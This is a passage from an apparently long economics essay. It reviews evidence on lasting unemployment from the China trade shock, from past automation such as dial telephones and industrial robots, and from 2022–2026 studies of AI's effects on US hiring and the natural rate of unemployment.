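Disability benefits can hide unemployment, to an extent that depends on the eligibility rules and on what other support is available. The Dutch program of the 1980s absorbed a large share of the workforce. The American program accounted for about a tenth of the employment loss from Chinese imports up to 2007, and Yagan found that it explained little of the loss after the Great Recession. Most of the Americans who left the labor force must have lived on something else, such as savings, pensions or a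 partner's income.

### Local losses and the national floor

None of this visibly raised the national unemployment rate, which had fallen to 3.5 percent by February 2020. Participation did not collapse either. Autor and colleagues report that the national ratio of jobs to working-age adults was 0.19 percentage points higher in 2019 than in 2001. Some places can therefore suffer for decades while national unemployment returns to its earlier low.

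But this does not prove that the China shock had no effect on national employment, which might have been higher without it. Like Yagan's comparison of Phoenix and San Antonio, the China shock studies measure only how much worse some areas did than others. Suppose there are two towns of equal size, and only one has factories that compete with imports. Here are three possible effects on their employment rates, in percentage points:

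| | Factory town | Other town | Difference | National effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other town gains jobs | −2 | +2 | 4 | 0 |
| Other town is unaffected | −4 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Other town also loses jobs | −5 | −1 | 4 | −3 |

The other town might gain if cheap imports left its residents with more money to spend, or if the central bank cut interest rates because of the layoffs. It might lose if people in the factory town stopped buying its products. Comparing the two towns gives a difference of four points in every case.

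Autor and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their method would miss any effect that was the same everywhere. They still assumed that the effect was national as well as local, and estimated that Chinese imports caused 44 percent of the national decline in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007, or 21 percent counting only the import growth that came from changes in China. They later looked for effects that spread from one zone to its neighbors and trading partners, and found little. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out effects that reach every zone alike through interest rates or prices.

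*You Autor Know*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that people have widely misread these studies as estimates of the overall effect of trade with China, partly because of questionable claims in the papers. The criticism is fair about national employment, but it does not undermine the local findings. Bertrand (2021), who commented on the second paper at a conference, also questioned how much of the national decline in manufacturing the China shock could explain, but she did not dispute that it had left some communities in a bad state.

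Some Americans clearly gained from trade with China. Consumers paid less for many goods, and Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021) describes the overall effect on the economy as positive but small. According to Autor and colleagues, even high estimates of the savings from lower prices imply that real incomes fell in many areas. Exports created few offsetting jobs, because US manufacturing imports from China grew about four times as much as exports to China between 2000 and 2012. In Autor and colleagues' first study, subtracting exports from imports reduced the estimated loss of factory jobs by a quarter.

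Germany did better because it sold China machine tools and cars while buying labor-intensive goods. Autor and colleagues recount that some regions lost jobs to imports while others gained jobs from exports, and that manufacturing employment fell less than in the United States. But the gains did not necessarily reach the people who had lost out. Research that Autor and colleagues cite found that German workers in industries competing with Chinese imports had slower earnings growth than similar workers in other industries.

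### What made the damage last

Recovery took so long partly because the factory job losses were concentrated in the same places. The US labor market creates and destroys millions of jobs every year, so the number of lost jobs alone does not explain the delay. In 33 of the 38 hardest-hit zones, manufacturing accounted for more than a quarter of employment in 2000. When a big employer closes in a town like that, its former workers compete with one another for the few jobs nearby, and local businesses lose customers. Autor and colleagues found that average weekly pay outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8 percent for each $1,000 of imports per worker. Factories that supplied the shrinking industries with lumber, textiles or screws also cut jobs, and they were often in the same area.

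Falling house prices may have kept people from leaving. Cheaper rent makes it easier to stay in a town with little work, while homeowners may be unable to sell for enough to buy a house somewhere better. Blanchard and Katz had already noticed that house prices fall when a state loses jobs, so real wages fall less than wages in dollars. They thought people moved mainly because they could not find work. If so, people who can retire or live on benefits should have less reason to move.

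Specialized skills probably mattered too, but the evidence is less direct. A furniture maker's experience is of little use to a hospital, and former factory workers who took jobs in other sectors generally earned less. Autor and colleagues found larger losses in zones that depended on a few industries than in more diverse ones, but could not be confident that the difference was real. The evidence on education is stronger, though it could mean either that graduates move more easily or that employers in growing industries wanted to be near them. State labor laws seem to have made little difference, since losses were just as bad where minimum wages were low and unions were weak.

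An earlier surge of imports from Japan had milder consequences. Japan's exports of cars and other durable goods grew rapidly between 1975 and 1985, but research that Autor and colleagues cite found no effect on employment rates in the American zones that competed with them. Those zones had higher incomes, more college graduates and more patents per person than the zones later exposed to Chinese imports.

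## Has automation ever raised long-run unemployment?

Tractors and combine harvesters replaced large numbers of farm workers, and the rotary dial replaced most local telephone operators. Yet Blanchard and Katz pointed out that unemployment in most countries had no trend over the twentieth century. No wave of automation has clearly raised a national unemployment rate permanently. How much this history should reassure us about AI depends on why people found other work each time and which people found it.

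### Displacement and new tasks

In the framework of Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, firms divide production into tasks and give each one to workers or to machines. The wage bill, everything employers pay their workers, is then

wage bill = value of output × labor's share of it

Automation lowers labor's share of income because machines take over tasks people used to do (the displacement effect). It also cuts costs, which raises output and increases demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). In the simplest version of the model, labor's share equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and output is worth $1,000, so workers receive $600. If machines take over six of those 60 tasks, labor's share falls to 54 percent, and output has to grow by about 11 percent to keep the wage bill at $600.

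Output will not grow much if the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about highly productive machines than about "so-so technologies" such as automated customer service, which replace people without saving much money. The same machine saves more where workers are scarce and expensive.

The productivity effect alone would leave people with fewer and fewer tasks. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, the invention of new tasks that people do better than machines has kept labor's share up. If firms in the example also create six such tasks to replace old ones that machines were already doing, labor's share returns to 60 percent.

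As American farms mechanized, labor's share of farm output fell from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870, when farming made up a third of the economy. But production shifted toward industry, where labor's share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890 as factories and offices created new kinds of jobs.

New tasks don't have to keep pace, though. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much each effect had added to or subtracted from yearly growth in the US wage bill per person:

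| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Total growth, including smaller effects | 2.5% | 1.33% |

New tasks made up for displacement almost exactly in the first period but for only half of it in the second, which reduced demand for labor by about 10 percent over those 30 years. These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement when labor's share of an industry's output fell by more than wages and the cost of capital could explain, but a rise in employers' market power could cause the same fall. They did find that the estimates were consistent with other measures of automation.

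A smaller wage bill can mean lower pay or fewer jobs, and the framework does not determine which. American unemployment was still low in early 2020, after three decades of weak growth in demand for labor, so most of the effect was probably on pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, blames the weak pay on employers' bargaining power instead. It argues that new jobs can make up for lost ones as long as total spending holds up, and points to the late 1990s, when the internet spread, productivity accelerated and unemployment fell.

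### The telephone operators

In most occupations, machines take over tasks gradually, which makes the effect on workers hard to isolate. Telephone operators, however, lost nearly all of their tasks at once, on a known date in each city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses those dates to study what happened to the operators and to the young women who entered the labor market after them.

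Telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born women with jobs did this work. As many as 40 percent of operators left each year, so about one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 were operators at some point. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began to install mechanical switches that callers controlled by turning a dial. Preparing a city took two or three years, but the changeover itself took a few minutes.

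Larger cities generally switched to dial telephone service first, but the timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 towns and small cities that had switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. After a switch, the number of young telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

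To track individual operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in the next census, ten years later, when many had married and changed their names. They matched the records using family trees that descendants had posted on a genealogy website. They then compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighborhoods, and with operators in places that had kept their switchboards.

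Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators and about 4 points less likely to be working at all. Among those who had been over 25, employment fell by about 7 points, equal to more than half of those who had lost their operator jobs. Women who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less. These averages probably understate the harm to women who wanted a career, because most operators would have left the job within ten years anyway.

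The next generation did better. The lost operator jobs had employed 0.66 percent of all white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 in the affected cities, but the share of that group with any job hardly changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error is more than 0.8 points either way, so the data cannot firmly rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs.

Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 and in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Because these are shares of employed women, they don't show whether as many women were working. Teenagers went mostly into restaurants, which paid less. Women in their early twenties were more likely to become secretaries, at similar pay.

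Feigenbaum and Gross think these new jobs appeared because employers found new uses for workers who had become available. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Doctors and lawyers, for example, might have wanted a stenographer for years but been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff. Cheaper telephone service cannot explain the jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after switching to dial, and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Wages did not visibly fall, although a change of up to 10 percent might not show up in the data.

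The women who held the jobs suffered lasting harm, but there is no clear sign of harm to those who started work later, which is the pattern to expect from transition damage. Conditions were favorable, though, because office work for women was expanding across the country and the lost jobs were a small part of the labor market. Where demand was weak, in the cities that the early years of the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch. It also recovered less well in manufacturing cities, whose main employers mostly hired men.

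### Robots in the United States and Germany

Industrial robots had a worse effect on local employment in the United States. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The most exposed zones had followed similar trends to the others before 1990, which makes it more likely that robots were the cause. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs, or roughly a quarter of one percent of American employment. Even if none of those jobs was ever replaced, the national unemployment rate would barely rise.

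Germany used many robots too, but Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues found no effect on total employment there between 1994 and 2014. Robots reduced the number of factory jobs, but growth in business services made up for the loss. Factory workers generally stayed with their employers, often in a different occupation. The factory jobs disappeared because firms hired fewer young people, who went into other industries instead. Among telephone operators, by contrast, the existing workers had to leave.

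Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that the age of the workforce explains the difference between the two countries. Germany was running short of middle-aged production workers, so its firms had more to gain from each robot, and the productivity effect was larger. Japan and South Korea, whose workforces were also aging fast, seem to have had better results than the United States too. This fits the theory, but a handful of countries is too few to test it well. German manufacturers also export a lot, so lower costs may have brought in foreign customers, and firms that keep and retrain their staff avoid much of the harm of displacement, whatever their reason for doing so.

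### Routine jobs and recessions

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu proposed a more direct link between automation and hysteresis. They studied routine occupations, such as bookkeeping and assembly work, in which people follow well-defined procedures that machines can often carry out. These occupations have been shrinking as a share of US employment since the 1980s. Jaimovich and Siu argued that nearly all of the decline happened in recessions, and that the jobs did not come back afterwards. In their account, this explains the "jobless recoveries", when employment grew slowly after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, and total employment would have rebounded if routine jobs had recovered as they did after earlier recessions.

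Firms may put off unpopular layoffs until a slump forces them to cut costs. But recessions also hit manufacturing and construction especially hard, and these industries employ many workers in routine jobs, so some of the concentration would have occurred without any new technology.

Evidence from other countries also weighs against the theory. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined recoveries in 17 developed countries with access to much the same technology. Outside the United States, employment recovered no more slowly than it had in the past, even in industries with many routine jobs. In the United States, *How computer automation affects occupations* found that occupations that use computers, including highly routine ones, have grown faster than others since 1980, and concluded that computers were not a source of significant net unemployment. But one computerized occupation can grow at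 the expense of another, so workers may still have had to change jobs.

Even if Jaimovich and Siu are right about timing, recessions may not have changed the eventual level of employment. Suppose new software will eliminate 100,000 bookkeeping jobs over ten years, and a recession in the third year leads firms to cut them all at once. By the tenth year, there are as many bookkeepers as there would have been without the recession, so the permanent loss is a structural shift. The recession does lasting harm of its own only if the bookkeepers fare worse because they all had to look for work at the same time in a bad labor market. Unemployment fell after all three recessions at the regular pace that Hall and Kudlyak measured.

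### Workers displaced by technology

Workers generally earn less for years after losing a job, and technology seems to make the loss larger. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Braxton and Taska measured how quickly employers added computer and software requirements to job advertisements in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, then matched this to a survey of displaced workers. Those from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most, and Braxton and Taska found that this was because many of them had switched occupations. Their old occupations still existed but now required skills they lacked, so they took lower-paid work that matched their existing skills.

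These workers may have lost their jobs for any reason, such as their employer going bankrupt. The 45 percent therefore measures how much technology adds to the cost of losing a job, not how many jobs it destroys. This finding is a clear example of skill obsolescence, which can happen while workers are still employed and go unnoticed until they are laid off.

New technology can hurt experienced workers even while it creates jobs in their occupation. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate technologies that save labor from those that make workers more productive. Labor-saving technologies predicted lower earnings and more job loss for workers of all kinds. Technologies that made workers more productive raised employment in the occupation but still predicted lower earnings for its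 older and better-paid members, presumably because their experience was worth less with the new tools.

In April 2026 two Goldman Sachs economists, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, published estimates of the effects of job losses caused by technology. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* that they identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980. They then followed more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s. The job losses therefore come mostly from computers, software and industrial machinery, and none of the estimates measures the effects of AI, although news reports presented them as a warning about it.

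The real earnings of people displaced from these occupations grew nearly 10 percentage points less over the next ten years than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. They also took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find work, and in a recession that gap widened by about three weeks. Their likelihood of leaving the labor force also rose by 5 points in a recession, relative to other displaced workers.

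Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost only about half as much, because they moved more easily into more analytical occupations. Mei and Rindels take this as a reason to worry less about new graduates, but that inference is weaker than the rest because it assumes that workers will still be able to move into analytical occupations despite AI. Their more cautious conclusion, which KTVZ quotes, is that AI-driven displacement "could impose lasting costs on affected workers". Forty years of evidence on earlier technologies supports it well.

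### How far the record supports a forecast

Goldman Sachs economists have also used history to forecast how many jobs AI will displace. They expect AI to raise labor productivity by 15 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Based on the past relationship between productivity gains and job loss, they forecast that 6 to 7 percent of jobs will disappear during the transition and that unemployment will be about 0.6 percentage points higher at its peak. Joseph Briggs, who worked on the forecast, said in a Goldman Sachs interview that there would be no permanent job loss "as long as we see history repeat itself". Because the forecast assumes that history will repeat itself, it is not independent evidence for that assumption.

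The historical record is also shorter than it seems, because there have been only a few big waves of automation, and they overlapped. If there were five waves, and each had a 45 percent chance of permanently raising unemployment, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of them did. It is therefore hard to rule out even quite a high risk from the count alone. The best reason for optimism is that economists have some idea of why employment recovered, and can check whether the same conditions still hold.

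The conditions are that spending stays strong and employers keep finding new work for people to do. The operators' successors found jobs in most cities, but not in those where the Depression was worst. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks have appeared more slowly since 1987 than before, and AI might also learn to do the new tasks. Autor's *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* describes how economists' optimism about technology has eroded over four decades as they have learned more about its effects.

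The speed of adoption could matter too. AT&T converted each city in minutes, but took almost 60 years to convert its whole network. Older operators in converted cities were more likely than others to move away, and for decades other cities still needed operators. If employers everywhere adopt a technology within a few years, moving will not help displaced workers much.

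## What has AI done to unemployment so far?

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes one economist who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and another who called it "shockingly weak".

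Unemployment can fall without new jobs if the number of people who want work stops growing. If the US labor force of about 170 million grew by 1 percent a year, the economy would have to add about 136,000 jobs a month to hold unemployment at 4 percent. If the labor force did not grow, the economy would not have to add any. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) cites the bank economist Bill Adams, who thinks an aging workforce and lower immigration have reduced the number of new jobs the country needs.

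According to Rainey, the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly figures, nearly all of that fall came between December 2025 and January 2026, and the labor force hardly changed between January and November. The Bureau updates its population estimates every January, so the fall may reflect that update rather than people giving up on finding work.

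There are few other signs of hidden unemployment. The prime-age employment rate is slightly above its 2007 average. In October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), only 448,000 people had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. However, 2.0 million people, more than a quarter of the unemployed, had been out of work for over six months. (The loss of 6,000 jobs means little by itself, since the survey of employers cannot reliably detect changes smaller than about 122,000.)

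Unemployment reached a recent low of 3.4 percent in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, according to Haver Analytics. It then rose by about one percentage point in two and a half years and has since fallen by nearly half that amount. Many things besides AI affected unemployment in those years, so economists look for AI's effect by comparing workers whose tasks it could perform with other workers.

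### Slower hiring in exposed jobs

The most direct test comes from Ahn and Carollo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, who gave workers in the monthly household survey two scores. AI exposure measures how many of the tasks in a person's occupation would take at most half as long with the help of a language model, at the same quality. AI adoption is the share of job advertisements in the person's industry that ask for AI or machine-learning skills. Ahn and Carollo then formed four groups, according to whether each score was above or below its 2025 average:

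| Exposure / adoption | Examples | Share of labor force | Average unemployment, 2012–2026 | Change, end of 2022 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | Software developers, lawyers, accountants | 24% | 3.4% | almost +1 point |
| High / low | Hospital nurses, construction managers | 27% | 3.2% | about +0.5 |
| Low / high | Car assemblers, power-line installers | 6% | 6.2% | slightly down |
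| Low / low | Schoolteachers, waiters, construction laborers | 43% | 6.7% | +0.4 |

Software developers, lawyers and accountants rarely become unemployed, but when they do, they take longer than most people to find another job. Since late 2022, their job-finding rate has fallen more than any other group's, while their separation rate, like everyone else's, has changed little.

In an ordinary slowdown, unemployment rises most among workers with low AI exposure, such as waiters and laborers. This time it rose most among office professionals, which is a good reason to suspect AI or something else specific to their jobs.

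Employers also seem to be changing what their existing staff do. From 2025 on, people in the most exposed occupations who stayed with the same employer became more likely to report that their duties had changed. Workers in these occupations also changed employers less often than before. Pay still grew faster in exposed occupations than in others after late 2022, but by a smaller margin than before.

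### Has the natural rate risen?

Slower job finding raises the natural rate only if it lasts. Ahn and Carollo therefore split each group's monthly job-finding and separation rates into a slow trend, a business cycle of about three years, and noise. They left out March 2020 to December 2021 because the pandemic distorted the data. A group's natural rate is *s* / (*s* + *f*), where *s* is its trend separation rate and *f* is its trend job-finding rate. The national natural rate is the average of the four groups' rates, weighted by size.

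The estimated national natural rate of unemployment was about 0.2 percentage points higher in May 2026 than at the end of 2022, equivalent to roughly 340,000 people. To measure each group's contribution, Ahn and Carollo held the groups' natural rates at their December 2022 levels, one after another, and recalculated the national rate. Workers with high AI exposure and high adoption accounted for about 0.12 points of the increase, and those with high exposure and low adoption for 0.05, a total of 0.17. The large group with low exposure and low adoption added another 0.05, perhaps because of immigration.

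Workers with high exposure and high adoption make up about a quarter of the labor force, so their own natural rate must have risen by about half a point. Their actual unemployment rate rose by almost a full point. The method thus treats roughly half of the increase as lasting and the rest as temporary. It is hard to be confident in that split because trend estimates are least reliable at the end of the data, where later months can show that an apparent trend was a long but temporary swing. With a three-year cycle, an unusually long hiring slump will also tend to look like a trend. Ahn and Carollo report a wide margin of error and present the result as a risk that the natural rate has gone up.

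They checked it with a new version of Jackman and Roper's mismatch formula, which compares where the job seekers are with where the vacancies are. A sector with more than its share of job seekers has fewer vacancies per job seeker than the rest of the economy, and this makes it harder to find work there. If vacancies per job seeker fall by 1 percent, the job-finding rate falls by *α* percent, where *α* is probably between 0.3 and 0.5. Large differences in people's chances of finding a job are therefore a sign of mismatch. If those chances roughly follow a bell curve, structural unemployment is

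*SU* ≈ *U* × *σ* / (*α* × *f* × √(2π))

Here *U* is the unemployment rate, *f* is the average monthly job-finding rate, and *σ* is the standard deviation of people's chances of finding a job in a given month. With *U* at 4 percent, *f* at 30 percent and *α* at 0.3, each additional percentage point of *σ* adds about 0.18 points to structural unemployment. Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models have increased *σ* by 0.8 percentage points since late 2022, which would raise structural unemployment by 0.14 points, or by 0.09 points if *α* is 0.5.

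The two estimates are similar, but the second is not a very strong check on the first. Nobody can observe a person's chance of finding a job, so Ahn and Carollo predicted it from characteristics such as age, education and the AI scores. They estimated these relationships on data from 2023 onward and applied them to every year. When AI skills spread faster through job advertisements in some industries than in others, the predicted chances diverge whether or not the true ones do. The formula also assumes that people with poor chances face a shortage of vacancies, but highly exposed workers have more vacancies per job seeker than other workers, and their searches take longer for other reasons.

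Some of the damage may already be fading. Ahn and Carollo report that in the first half of 2026, job finding and job switching began to recover among workers with high exposure and high adoption, and vacancies per job seeker rose. They suggest that employers had become less uncertain about the economy and about what AI can do. Overall unemployment has fallen further since their data ended. If hiring of exposed workers also kept improving, applying the same method would probably now give a smaller increase in the natural rate.

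Wage growth is better evidence about the natural rate than the fall in unemployment, because unemployment can stay below the natural rate for a while. Carbonaro reports that average hourly pay grew by 3.0 percent over the year to November, the slowest pace since May 2021. If slowing wage growth means that unemployment is above the natural rate, as Ball assumed, the natural rate should not be much above 4 percent. But wages could also be growing slowly because AI has made workers more reluctant to ask for raises.

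### How much of the slowdown involves AI?

Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks also found that exposed workers had more trouble finding jobs. Kaymak (2026) of the Cleveland Fed found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. Workers in those occupations took longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs any faster.

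*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, a 2026 Richmond Fed paper by Borovičková and Macaluso, attributes the recent rise in unemployment almost entirely to people leaving unemployment more slowly. Their follow-up, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), measures AI's part in this by comparing people who almost always have a job, about 55 percent of the population, with a smaller group who are just as committed to working but become unemployed more often. In past booms and slumps, the rates at which the two groups left unemployment rose and fell together. Since 2023, the rate has fallen more for people who almost always have a job than for the other group, mainly among those in occupations with above-median AI exposure.

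But few of the unemployed belong to that hard-hit group. Borovičková and Macaluso calculate that the group accounts for at most about a third of the total decline between July 2023 and March 2026. Workers in less exposed occupations account for about half. Retraining programs for people displaced by AI would therefore miss most of the people who are finding it harder to get work.

Ahn and Carollo, by contrast, attribute more than three-quarters of the rise in the natural rate to exposed workers. They tried to remove the business cycle before measuring, while Borovičková and Macaluso divided up the whole decline. The two results can both be right if most of the slowdown is temporary and affects everyone, and the small part that lasts falls mainly on exposed workers.

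Borovičková and Macaluso attribute a decline common to all groups to the general economy and an extra decline among exposed workers to AI. Neither assumption is entirely safe. If uncertainty about AI made firms cautious about hiring anyone, that effect would be part of the common decline. Exposed and less exposed workers had diverged like this only once before, in the early 2000s. Borovičková and Macaluso connect that episode with the spread of personal computers, but the dot-com crash was also putting technology workers out of work at the time. That gap soon closed, whatever its cause.

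### Young workers

Firms that expect AI to take over routine office tasks can save money most easily by hiring fewer beginners. The best-known evidence that they are doing so is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. According to a summary of the 2025 version in *AI Paradox* (Brault, Yang and Haghighi, 2026), employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer support, had fallen by 13 percent in relative terms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had kept growing. The losses for young workers were much smaller where AI mostly helps people do tasks than where it mostly automates them.

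A relative fall doesn't necessarily mean that jobs disappeared. If jobs increase by 15 percent in one group of occupations and stay level in another, the second group has fallen by 13 percent relative to the first. Brault and colleagues describe the ADP result as stagnation more than outright job loss. A 2026 version of the paper is one of several recent studies that find sizeable declines in employment or hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, or a rise in their unemployment claims, according to *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026).

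Fairlie and Wu found no such damage in the unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer in school, and focused on June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, as new graduates start looking for work. They expected 2026 to be the first summer in which firms used AI widely enough for its effects to be visible.

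Graduate unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. When Fairlie and Wu included graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively looking, the rate was nearly two points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

These results can both be true because the ADP study counts jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count people without any job. A computer science graduate who cannot get a programming job and sells phones instead lowers the number of young programmers but not the number of employed graduates. Kahn found that graduates responded similarly to earlier slumps. If AI has the same effect, it could damage careers without raising unemployment. Some young people may also have stayed in school, which would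 remove them from Fairlie and Wu's sample.

Fairlie and Wu's result is also less certain than "no jump" suggests. Recent graduates are a small part of the monthly household survey, so it could easily miss a moderate increase in their unemployment. And if AI had already reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025, those summers would be a poor baseline.

The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* argues that young workers face a weak job market whether or not AI is responsible, and that a degree protects them less than it used to. This loss of protection began long before AI, as did the fall in graduate employment that Rothstein found. According to Business Journal Daily's *Job Advantage for College Grads Shrinks, Economic Adviser Says*, Kaymak's earlier research found that before 2000, recent graduates spent less time unemployed than people with only a high school education, and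 that the pattern changed after that.

### 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that the country would have about 33.4 million of these jobs if the 2005–19 growth trend had continued, but it has about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs.

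The fall of 700,000 in white-collar employment is better evidence than the gap of 1.5 million. The gap depends on how many office jobs there would have been without AI, which nobody knows, and the old trend comes from years when the labor force was still growing. But slow labor force growth cannot explain why white-collar employment fell while other employment rose.

The missing jobs have not left a comparable number of office workers unemployed. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, unemployment was 2.6 percent in October. Researchers from both groups say firms never hired the missing workers. Most of these people must be doing something else, and some may be earning less than they would have in an office.

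They also found that in industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, it was almost unchanged. This fits the ADP evidence on young workers, although the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when some of these industries hired unusually many people.

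Recent figures are more mixed. The insurance industry, which does a lot of clerical work, had lost jobs for 13 months in a row by November, according to an economist Carbonaro quotes. But professional and business services gained 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That sector includes law firms, accounting firms and consultancies, but also temp agencies and cleaning companies. If AI were steadily reducing office jobs, its rapid improvement over that year should have made the sector shrink faster.

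### Interest rates and the pandemic hiring boom

Hiring in exposed occupations may have slowed for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, whose study is described in a Brookings review, found that job postings had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT was available. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. Higher rates plausibly hurt technology companies more than most, because investors become less willing to wait for profits that are many years away.

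Many of the same companies had also hired very quickly in 2021 and 2022. Suppose a software firm needs 100 developers, has 120 after the boom, and loses 10 percent of them each year as people leave. If it hires nobody, it has 108 after one year and about 97 after two. It shrinks to the right size without layoffs, but new graduates cannot get a job there for almost two years. If many firms did this, unemployed people would find jobs more slowly but separations would not increase, which is what the Federal Reserve studies found.

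The effects of overhiring should fade with time. If overhiring was the main cause, hiring of exposed workers should have picked up by now, four years after the hiring boom. If AI was the main cause, hiring should stay weak or get worse as AI improves. The recovery that Ahn and Carollo saw in early 2026 and the growth in professional services both favor a temporary cause. But a few months of recovery can't settle the question, and the boom in AI investment could be creating some office jobs while AI replaces others.

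Employers' accounts of their own decisions are also inconclusive. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) describes reports that the regional Federal Reserve banks collected from businesses in January. Most said AI had not yet had much effect on employment but expected more in the coming years. A staffing firm said some larger companies had laid people off to cut costs, not because of AI, but an IT services firm had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. Brookings warns that executives may exaggerate AI's role because crediting a new technology is more flattering than admitting they hired too many people.

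### Measuring exposure

Nearly all of these studies depend on scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI, and the scores differ. Ahn and Carollo used task ratings that GPT-4 produced in 2023. Borovičková and Macaluso used a score from 2020, before any widely used language model existed. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on how much workers use it.

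The choice of data can matter at least as much. According to Brookings, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. Their broad conclusion held across several exposure scores. They used the same household survey as the Federal Reserve economists, but their 2025 study could not include the most recent year.

If an exposure score misclassifies some workers roughly at random, exposed and unexposed workers will look more alike than they are, and a study will understate the effect of AI. But if the score also reflects something else that exposed occupations have in common, the study may find an effect of AI where there is none. For example, many exposed jobs are in industries that overhired, and many are easy to do from home. Fairlie and Wu related graduate unemployment in 2026 to both AI exposure and remote work, and reported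 some evidence of a link with remote work. Ahn and Carollo controlled for education, age and the number of vacancies per job seeker in each occupation, which rules out some but not all of these explanations.

Researchers can also look for disruption without exposure scores by measuring how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. Brookings reports that over three recent years the mix changed about as fast as it did in the years after 1984, when offices were adopting computers, and after 1996, when businesses were starting to use the internet. The change did not speed up after the release of ChatGPT.

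### Evidence from other countries

Most of the research is about the United States. Brault and colleagues at the Bank of Canada reviewed the evidence in March 2026 and concluded that most advanced economies had not seen a significant change in employment or unemployment directly attributable to AI. Labor markets were cooling in many of these countries, but interest rates and other ordinary causes could also explain that.

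Brault and colleagues also cite a Danish survey in which 8 percent of employees said they had taken on new tasks after the arrival of language models. This fits the American evidence that employers have changed the work of existing staff more than they have laid people off. But the review relies largely on research from 2025 or earlier, so it offers little evidence on the effects of the much more capable systems that firms have adopted since. Comparing countries could eventually help separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, if some countries raised rates as much as the United States did but adopted AI more slowly.

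## Which mechanisms would apply when cognitive work is automated?

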